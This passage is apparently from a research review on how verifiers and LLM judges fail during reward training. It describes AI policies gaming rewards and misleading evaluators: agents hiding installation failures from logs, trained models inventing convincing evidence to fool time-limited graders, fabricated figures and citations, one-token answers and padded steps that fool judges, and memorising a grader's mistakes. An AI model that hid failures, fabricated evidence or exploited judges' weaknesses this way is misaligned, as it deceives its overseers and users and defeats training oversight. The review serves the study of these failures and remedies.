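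Retraining the judge on the new summaries would remove that incentive but would not restore the lost information. Once every summary contains figures, the judge has to give them all the same score, and the policy learns nothing more about faithfulness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) finds a similar pattern in judges without a reference answer. These judges measure plausibility, and training leads the policy to the wrong answers they accept.

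Feedback from a judge that sees only one end of the relation can make answers worse even without training. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers to a test of instruction following in response to a judge's comments. The original answers met 84% of the constraints, but those revised after comments from a judge that could not read the instructions met 70%. Answers revised without any comments met 87%, and answers revised from an exact list of the failures met 90%. Hiding the whole task from a judge is an extreme condition, but a judge that saw the user's request without the constraints lowered the score nearly as much.

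### When the verifier has the relatum but can't use it

In the cases so far, the verifier's input has lacked the other end of the relation. That end can also be present but too difficult or resource-intensive to use. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) distinguishes evaluators who lack access to everything an AI system did from evaluators who have the complete record but lack the ability to judge it. For example, a person may be able to read every line of an attempted proof without being able to tell whether it is correct.

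Mason and Anand model a verifier that checks an answer only if the check fits within its budget. One example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In one possible world, the study exists and the policy reports it correctly, while in another, the study doesn't exist and the policy makes up the same report. If checking whether the study exists would exceed the budget, the verifier observes the same thing in both worlds and gives the same reward, which produces the same training update. The policy therefore can't learn from these rewards to give the report in the first world and abstain in the second.

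The argument from the two leaflets applies to every answer that the verifier leaves unchecked, but it doesn't determine whether the policy will fabricate or abstain. Mason and Anand add that supervisors usually prefer a plausible answer to none, which favours fabrication. They limit their result to checking models already in use, because people preparing training data can spend longer on each example. However, a reward in reinforcement learning has to score many thousands of answers, so checking is often limited there too.

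A better judge can help when the relatum is in the input but hard to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In classical information theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, but nobody can use it without decrypting them. Computation can therefore create *usable* information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. A stronger judge, more time or a better tool can in principle reduce the error rate to zero if the relatum is in the input and settles the question, but only to the Bayes error if the relatum is absent.

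Sometimes the judge also needs only part of the source. When Kumar and colleagues placed the right source among ten irrelevant documents, the judge found 2 to 5 percentage points fewer of the errors. When they instead gave it only the most relevant 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as with the full source.

### Feedback from evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the consequences for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Let $s$ be the full sequence of events when an AI agent carries out a task, $G(s)$ its true value, and $O(s)$ the part that the evaluator observes. From this observation the evaluator forms a belief $B$ about what may have happened, and scores the agent by the average value under that belief:

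$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s').$$

Two sequences that look the same to the evaluator get the same score, just as the summary did with either leaflet. If the learning algorithm is designed on the false assumption that the evaluator saw everything, it searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average score $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ rather than the highest average true value $J(\pi)$.

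The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Their averages under a policy $\pi$ are $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its $J$ are both lower, so it gives up real value to make a good impression.

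The main theorem compares a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$ with one that is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$. If the events fully determine the observation, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The proof rests on the identity

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi).$$

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

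In one of their examples, an agent has installed graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its chips. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but then a failure subtracts a further $r$ because the user dislikes hidden failures. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. An evaluator who sees that log assigns probability $p_H$ to a hidden failure.

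Take $r = 5$, $p_H = 0.2$ and a 50% chance that the installation succeeds.

| Outcome | True value | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Failure shown in the log | −4 | −4 |
| Failure hidden | −9 | −1 |

The score of −1 is a weighted average, with an 80% belief that the agent stopped, worth 1, and a 20% belief in a hidden failure, worth −9. An open attempt averages 3.5 in both columns. An attempt with suppressed messages has a true average of 1 but an average score of 5, so training favours suppression. Suppressing the messages scores higher than an open attempt whenever $p_H < 5/(5+r)$, a threshold of 0.5 here. In simulations, the agents changed their behaviour exactly at the predicted threshold.

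More suspicion can make the agent's behavior worse. If the chance of success is only 20%, an open attempt averages −1, so the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But an evaluator with $p_H = 0.6$ gives the silent log an average score of −5, so the agent scores higher by openly attempting an installation that isn't worth trying, which is called overjustification.

Lang and colleagues also prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ if the evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it. In the summary example, a judge that knew how often this policy invents figures would get the average right, but it still couldn't tell which summaries are faithful.

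If the learning algorithm is given an exact model of what evaluators believe after each observation, it can try to correct for what they missed. But even unlimited comparisons may fit several value functions equally well. Apart from an irrelevant constant, the feedback determines $G$ only up to adding a function that some reward could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of such functions the ambiguity. In the CUDA example, a success leaves the same log with or without suppressed messages, so the feedback determines only a weighted average of the two values. The algorithm could assign a huge value to success with suppressed messages and offset it with a low value for ordinary success. In a second example, which involves installing a different software package, the ambiguity is zero. Modelling the evaluator's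 beliefs produced the best policy in three of four test cases where the standard method had failed, though the team attributes one of the three to luck.

Lang and Forré extend the theory to evaluators who see everything but misunderstand some of it. They assume that people score work by adding up the features they believe it has, each weighted by how much they value it. In one example, an evaluator reads four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Because the evaluator noticed no vulnerabilities, the scores would be the same whatever the evaluator thinks of them, and a learner could conclude that vulnerabilities are desirable.

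A fifth piece of code resolves the ambiguity. It has the same features as the misjudged one, but this time the evaluator spots the vulnerability. The difference between the two scores is the value the evaluator places on that vulnerability. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible piece of work are a linear combination of the features the evaluator perceived in the examples.

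Applying this correction requires knowing which features the code really has, as well as what the evaluator believed. Something other than the evaluator must therefore detect the missed vulnerability, so the method still requires access to the other end of the relation.

### When surface cues are good enough

People can often judge relations well from surface cues. Employers read cover letters without having seen the applicants work, and in the summary example, summaries with figures were twice as likely to be faithful. Access to the document might seem unnecessary when a cue is accurate.

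Selecting for figures can make summaries more faithful if optimization is weak. Suppose a developer leaves the policy unchanged, samples two summaries of each document, and chooses one with figures if there is one. If the samples are independent, 75% of the chosen summaries have figures, and the share that is faithful rises from 60% to $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 70\%$. With more samples, that share approaches 80%. Choosing among existing summaries relies on the correlation between figures and faithfulness, which training can break. Stopping training early, or penalizing the policy for moving far from the original model, should preserve some of the correlation.

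Under stronger optimization, the cue has to be harder to fake than to earn. Research on strategic classification studies this problem in people who know how an algorithm will assess them. *Strategic Classification* (2015) gives the example of a school that considers how many books an applicant has at home. Books are cheap, so parents can fill an attic with unread ones. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes the usual assumption that people manipulate a feature as long as they gain more from a better classification than they lose by manipulating it.

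*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines gaming as a change that affects the classification but not the truth, and improvement as one that affects both. Reading the document more carefully and reporting its figures would be improvement, while inventing figures would be gaming. Both earn the same reward, so whichever takes less effort tends to prevail. The balance can also shift with the reward. In the model of *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), gaming and improvement coexist, and where gaming occurs depends on the classifier.

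How hard a cue is to fake in training depends roughly on how rarely the policy produces the fake, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy actually samples. An invented figure is therefore much easier to learn than a fake proof that Lean accepts. Other cues in ordinary prose are also easy to fake. Mason and Anand found that made-up answers tended to be longer than factual ones, so length alone would identify the made-up answer in about 63% of random pairs. But if a judge penalized length, the policy could make up shorter answers.

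The effort needed to produce a signal can also fall suddenly, as it did for cover letters. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were in wide use, a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering their bid by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and predicted whether the applicant would complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion.

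In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a tailored letter with one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks then fell by 52%. It fell even for letters that applicants had written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which letters the tool had written. Employers began to rely more on applicants' reputation scores, which summarize their past work on the site and are harder to fake than a letter.

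## Which ground truths can a verifier reach?

An employer on Freelancer.com can find out how well an applicant works only by hiring them and waiting. Verifiers are often in the same position. Somebody can usually reach the relatum eventually, but for training it matters who can reach it, what resources they need, and whether they can do it before the reward must be assigned.

| Relatum | Who can reach it, and when | A reward in use | Typical failure |
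|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | any verifier, at once | share of a query's essential details that a rewritten query keeps | padding the rewrite |
| Stored reference answer | a verifier with the answer key, once someone has settled the answer | 1 if a judge finds that the answer matches the key | a weak judge accepts a long wrong answer |
| Facts that can be looked up | a verifier with a search tool, in seconds or minutes | share of an answer's claims that web pages support | few claims, or true claims that are beside the point |
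| Result of running code or an experiment | a verifier with enough computing power, once the run ends | accuracy of a model trained by a proposed method | convergence on simple ideas |
| Future events | everyone, but only after the event | accuracy of a stated probability | the outcome leaks into the forecaster's sources |
| The user's real needs | mainly the user, often only after acting on the advice | the user's satisfaction rating | pleasing but misleading advice |
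| The model's own beliefs and computation | no verifier directly | a score for each written step of reasoning | convincing steps that have no bearing on the answer |

A reward can fail even when the ground truth is easy to reach. *Need to Know* (2026) trains a model to remove private details from a user's query before sending it to a remote chatbot. A padded rewrite could cover more of the query's essential details by luck, so the reward also penalizes length. When the ground truth is a stored reference, the weak point is the comparison. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4o to compare answers with the key, and warns that a less capable judge may accept very long, wrong answers.

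Using experiments as rewards takes a lot of computing hardware. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had a language model propose better ways to train other models, and based its reward on the results of running each proposal. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same design, reports using 256 or 1,024 graphics processors for one batch of proposals. Training improved the average proposal but not the best one, because the model converged on simple ideas. These ideas worked, so the failure looks more like a proxy gap than the trivial satisfaction that the hypothesis predicts for an accessible relatum.

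To reward forecasts of future events, *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a forecaster on questions whose outcomes were already known and filtered its web searches to keep those outcomes out. *FutureWorld* (2026) stores forecasts and fills in the reward after the event. Wang and colleagues note that the evaluator typically sees only the final answer and the surface of the reasoning, not the model's own computation.

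### Looking facts up during training

VeriScore is a program that checks long answers by splitting them into claims, searching the web for each claim and asking a language model whether the results support it. This took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) ran the steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds, making it practical to check the same facts during training.

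A reward for the share of supported claims taught the policy to give shorter, less detailed answers, since one safe fact scores as well as fifty. Rewarding detail as well created a different problem. Asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment replied that he is an immigration attorney, admitted that it had few details about him, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. The final reward therefore had three terms. If $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ the number that the search supports, the reward is

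$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}],$$

where a language model decides whether the answer is better. Adding a supported claim always raises the first two terms, whatever the claim is about. For example, one true claim gives 0.5 in the first term and nine give 0.9. Only the third term can penalize irrelevance. With this reward, the share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average across six benchmarks, and the answers contained 23% more correct facts without becoming less helpful.

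That balance is easily upset. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran FactGRPO, whose main reward term has the same form. The relevance term contributed little, and the reward rose as the policy added true but irrelevant claims. Both failures are cases of trivial satisfaction, as the hypothesis predicts.

### How access comes in degrees

A verifier with a search tool can reach a fact only if it finds the right page. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the first search missed part of the evidence for 19 claims that the available Wikipedia pages could have settled. Follow-up searches completed the evidence for at most three of them. In *CaseFacts* (2026), a test of claims about US Supreme Court rulings, web search lowered a language model's scores, partly because the search returned loosely related cases and cases outside the test's list.

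A judge can also reach some ground truths from memory. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the evidence for 300 claims with passages written for other claims, so the judges should have declined to rule. A 9-billion-parameter judge still ruled on 43 claims and matched the reference label on 27, while a 27-billion-parameter judge ruled on 21 and matched it on 17. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes starting with the source that uses the fewest resources. The judge relies on memory if it is confident, searches the web if it is not, and abstains if it remains uncertain.

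People and models can differ in how well they use the same access. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters with web access were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a model with a search engine. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those people the model's search results and selected quotations raised it to 91.3%.

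Showing raters the model's verdict and confidence made them rely on the model too much. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result. Seeing a model's two candidate answers improved people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but did not improve it significantly when the model was wrong. Evidence brings the rater closer to the relatum than a verdict does, because a verdict conveys only the model's interpretation of it.

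More time helps if the grader knows how to use it. GPQA tests biology, physics and chemistry with four-option questions, so guessing should get 25% right. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right with web access and more than 30 minutes per question, while experts got 65%. Assistance can also help graders do more in limited time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant made people reviewing court cases 6.0% more accurate and over 25% faster.

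### Grading under a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a policy affects the judgments of graders with limited time. One task used QuALITY questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The policy, based on Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Each of 35 graders then had three minutes with the passage and the argument to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a policy based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for APPS problems. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The correct labels came from readers without a time limit for QuALITY and from an average of 34 tests per problem for APPS.

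The graders measured the effect of training but did not supply the reward. For QuALITY, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the policy earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests. This imitated graders in a pilot study, who had written only 2.4 simple tests per program.

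| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Graders' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the policies' correctness. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. The graders spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become careless. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the graders wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness rose and wrong answers misled graders much less.

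*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) changed what the QuALITY result means by finding in the code that the reward models never received the passage. The policy received only about 480 tokens of it, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as insufficient to answer the question. The reward model therefore couldn't check answers against the passage, and the policy usually lacked the information to find the right one, so persuasion was the main thing left for it to learn. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately to simulate realistic human evaluation, but the original paper does not mention this.

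Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both models, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Training with the general reward model then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. Because it no longer fell as the reward rose, they conclude that reward hacking had disappeared. But accuracy on a two-way choice has little room to fall below chance, and a reward that rises without a gain in accuracy would still count toward gameability.

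This is close to the experiment the hypothesis needs, in which a verifier has the relatum in some runs and lacks it in others. However, the policy had the passage in the same runs as the verifier, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the policy having it from the effect of the verifier having it. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human study or test the other two rewards. The programming result is less compromised, though the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions there too. The part of the original finding that remains is that people who had the passage, but only three minutes to use it, accepted about two-thirds of the trained policy's wrong answers.

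### Grading after the consequences

Advice is hard to judge when it is given, because its value depends on what happens to the person who follows it. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on immediate satisfaction increased the share of answers with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%, but also made misleading language more common.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a later rating would help. Its chatbot advised a shopper who was choosing among three products and had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Only the chatbot could see a table of the products' features. The shopper's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

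A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations to produce the training data. With immediate feedback, it judged each conversation right after deciding what to buy. With hindsight feedback, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B on each kind of feedback. Immediate feedback produced an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Hindsight feedback produced a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher utility, 0.18. In one conversation, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the model trained on hindsight feedback told the shopper that none did.

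The next test used 200 human participants and two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy the product, and again after buyers had learned whether it met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the regret rate measured how often they did.

| Feedback used in training | Immediate rating | Later rating | True utility | Regret rate |
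|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so a policy trained on those ratings could hardly have learned to prefer the honest one. The ratings differed clearly only after people knew what they had bought.

The simulated outcomes did not have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot model simulated them itself, utility was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that errors in the simulation don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of longer and more complicated processes. The method is easier to apply in this shop, where one feature decides whether a purchase was good, than elsewhere.

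### When the policy lacks the relatum

The shopping chatbot could see the product table, so it could give honest advice once training rewarded it. The policy in the original QuALITY experiment usually couldn't have found the right answer under any reward. Even when the verifier has perfect access to the ground truth, a reward can depend on a relation that the policy can satisfy only by guessing.

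Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using mathematics problems that lack necessary information. In one, somebody erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original problem, the list starts at 1. Without that detail there are infinitely many solutions, but a model trained only on solvable problems assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

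Training on solvable problems gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right had a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. After this training, four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters refused almost none of the unanswerable mathematics problems. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) finds the same incentive in the tests that developers use to compare models. Only one of the evaluations it reviewed gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

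Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Suppose that, given what the policy can see, a problem is unanswerable with probability $q$, and that the policy would solve it with probability $p$ if it were answerable. Answering earns $(1-q)p$ on average and refusing earns $q$, so refusing is better when

$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

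For $p = 0.5$, the threshold is one third. Only 10% of the problems are unanswerable, so refusing everything would not increase the reward. The policy has to recognize which problems lack something needed to answer them.

Three of the four models learned to refuse unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to between 73% and 94% on three sets of such questions, one of them factual rather than mathematical. Its accuracy on solvable problems fell by 0 to 8 points, depending on the test. The smallest model still refused no more than 4% of the unanswerable mathematics problems, so the incentive alone was not enough. The verifier's access to the ground truth was also imperfect, because a language model had removed the information and a manual check found that about 13% of its changes had not worked as intended.

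A teacher that has more information than the policy can cause a related problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews methods in which one copy of a model sees the solution and trains another copy that does not. In one experiment, this made reasoning models up to 17% worse. According to the review, a teacher that sees the solution stops expressing uncertainty, and the student learns the same confidence without the information that justified it.

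Invented references may have a similar origin. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that the rate of fabricated legal and medical citations varied with the stage of training and with a cue in the prompt. A reward for surface features would have favoured the model that fabricated more, but the experiment could not identify which reward, if any, was responsible. The paper adds that the model may not internally represent the difference between real and invented references. In that case, a verifier that looks up every citation could still penalize the invented ones, but the model would need a search tool, or the option of citing nothing, to avoid them reliably.

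## What does a judge reward when it has no answer key?

A judge without an answer key still has the question, the answer and what it learned in training. It may compare the answer with the question, or it may base its score almost entirely on the answer's text. Researchers can test which it does by removing or changing the question and checking whether the score changes.

### Hiding the question

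The test comes from research on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, two teams gave models only the second sentence. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues) reported about 67% accuracy on a standard dataset where guessing gets about a third. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues) reported the same weakness in several other datasets. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues in them, such as the word "nobody" in sentences meant to contradict the first.

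Such a result shows that a model can do well without the first sentence, but a model given both sentences may still use the first. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) edited the first sentences and found that a model trained on complete pairs responded to the edits, even though its training data contained such clues.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that read a math question and a step-by-step solution, then estimate whether the solution is right without seeing a correct answer. The researchers sampled 32 solutions per question from a small Qwen model and scored each one with and without the question. The questions came from four sets, including MATH-500 and GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Removing the question changed the scores little. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions changed them more, and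 replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Removing the question also changed the ranking of solutions less than pairing them with the wrong questions or cutting the first half of their steps.

The team then used the reward models to choose the best of several solutions. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four datasets.

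| Solver and reward model | One solution | Best of several | Best, question removed | Best, wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, process (best of 16) | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, outcome (best of 8) | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, process (best of 8) | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Choosing among solutions improved the Qwen solver's score by only 2.1 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 0.4 points. For the Llama solver, removing the question reduced the gain by 3.0 of 10.4 points with one reward model and 1.9 of 8.2 with the other. So the reward models kept between 71% and 81% of their benefit without the question. This is plausible because a written solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, and arithmetic mistakes are visible in the working.

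Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that the question matters less than people assume. The last column of the table supports a weaker conclusion. A reward model that ignored the question would choose equally well with the wrong one, but for the Llama solver, the wrong question eliminated the entire gain over a single solution. A solution is wrong for a question with different numbers, so a working verifier should change its score. These two reward models seem to compare the solution with the question when they have it, and to choose fairly well from the solution text alone when they don't. The evidence is less reassuring for the Qwen setup, where choosing with the wrong question still beat a single solution by a point.

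The solvers in this experiment were all trying to solve the right problem. A policy trained against a judge that never sees the question could earn the reward by neatly solving an easier one. Some benchmarks now routinely check for this. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public-law exams, gives its judges two control answers, the model solution to a different case and an answer that only repeats the facts of the case.

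The reverse test changes the text and leaves its correctness alone. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, added redundant steps to solutions, reordered steps that did not depend on each other, or inserted words such as "clearly". If a process reward model averages its step scores, adding $m$ steps with mean score $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ to $k$ steps with mean score $\bar r$ changes the total by

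$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r).$$

Padding therefore raises a solution's score whenever the added steps score above the average of the rest. For example, adding four restatements that each score 0.9 to a six-step solution that averages 0.7 raises the average to 0.78. With one widely used model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, redundant steps raised the score by more than a tenth for 47.6% of solutions. Another, Math-Shepherd, was more sensitive to order, and reordering the steps raised the score by that much for 32.8% of solutions. Confident wording had smaller effects. Shihab and colleagues did not train a policy on these scores, but the experiments on length showed that policies learn padding easily.

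### Grading the same answers with and without a key

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that a judge without a correct reference can agree well with human annotators overall and still do badly on the questions it can't answer itself. Giving the judge a good reference helped more than using a stronger judge. Qwen 2.5 7B with good references agreed with the annotators better than GPT-4o did with model-generated ones.

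Kumar and colleagues measured a judge's balanced accuracy with and without supporting material. It reached 64.5% with neither a reference answer nor background material, 85.2% with relevant background knowledge, and 91.9% with the reference answer instead. The last figure is high partly because a correct answer often repeats the reference, so the judge can match the text. The advantage of having a reference disappears when many different answers are acceptable. Given a reference summary, a judge began to flag correct sentences in other summaries as errors, though the effect was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

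A key can also be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) asked people to label 141 answers to open-ended questions. Exact matching against the reference list accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones, partly because some were paraphrases or were missing from the list. A language model can recognize a paraphrase, but it can't tell from the list alone which correct answers are missing. In another sample, the dataset's labels marked 26 factually correct answers as wrong. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1, while judges with facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

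Judges sometimes ignore an answer key even when they have one. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with different answers and instructed judges to grade by the references they were given. The judges often failed to do so when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training. Ignoring the key would help when the key is wrong, but it makes the reward depend on the judge's own knowledge again.

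Developers can use a few correct labels to measure a judge's bias, then rely on the judge for the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that this can at most halve the number of correct labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The result applies to measuring a model's average performance, which is easier than getting individual answers right, as a reward must.

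### Near-empty answers that win reward

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that some judges approved a colon as an answer even though they had the answer key. They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and had to decide whether the two answers matched. The policy's answers shrank to openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", fewer than 30 tokens long, and the judge kept accepting them.

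The team then tried ten such responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically as a verifier, still accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8% of the questions from MATH, a set of competition problems.

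This is verifier error even though the judges had access to the relatum, the reference answer. The hypothesis predicted mainly trivial satisfaction in such cases. The judges could have reached a correct verdict by comparing the response with the reference, but they did not reliably do so. The strategy was also very easy to find, because models often begin a solution with "Let's solve this problem step by step" and the policy only had to learn to stop there.

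Zhao and colleagues found two effective remedies, one of which was to retrain the judge. They took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Although none of the ten test responses were among these fragments, the smaller retrained judge accepted them only 0.1% of the time. It also agreed with human labels about as well as the best judges tested.

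The other remedy was to hide the question from the judge. On GSM8K, this cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of the near-empty responses from 87.6% to zero, and on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%. A judge needs only the two answers to decide whether they match mathematically. Seeing the question may lead the judge to work out a solution and approve that instead, though the experiment does not establish the cause. Hiding the question helped much less on NaturalReasoning, a set of more general questions, where acceptance fell from 62.3% to 50.1%.

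Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably lower acceptance. Average acceptance fell to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter judge but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for a 7-billion-parameter version. The list of ten responses is also not exhaustive. A search for similar phrases found "mental process", which GPT-4o accepted as the answer to 16.1% of GSM8K questions.

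### What a policy learns from its grader

A judge's mistakes do more damage if the policy applies what it learned from them to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs. Their policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, either gave a short answer to a factual question or replied "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run trained a policy with GRPO on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

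The graders differed widely in how much information they had. One was an ordinary answer key. Five were judges, each roughly the size of the policies, that gave a probability that the answer was correct without using a reference answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, also judged without a reference, and another judge was given one. For some runs, Yue and Vance built artificial graders with errors they chose.

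The results depended heavily on the judge's threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies it trained learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance so also tried higher thresholds. At one of these, a judge accepted as many answers as were correct under the answer key, and at the strictest it accepted only 35%.

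When judges graded single answers, the gaming that policies learned hardly carried over to new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, so the policy had learned that judge's particular mistakes. On new questions the difference was 3 points. An artificial grader that accepted a fixed, arbitrary 35% of wrong answers shows the same pattern more clearly. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, as expected by chance. The policy had gamed the grader by memorizing which wrong answers were accepted for each training question.

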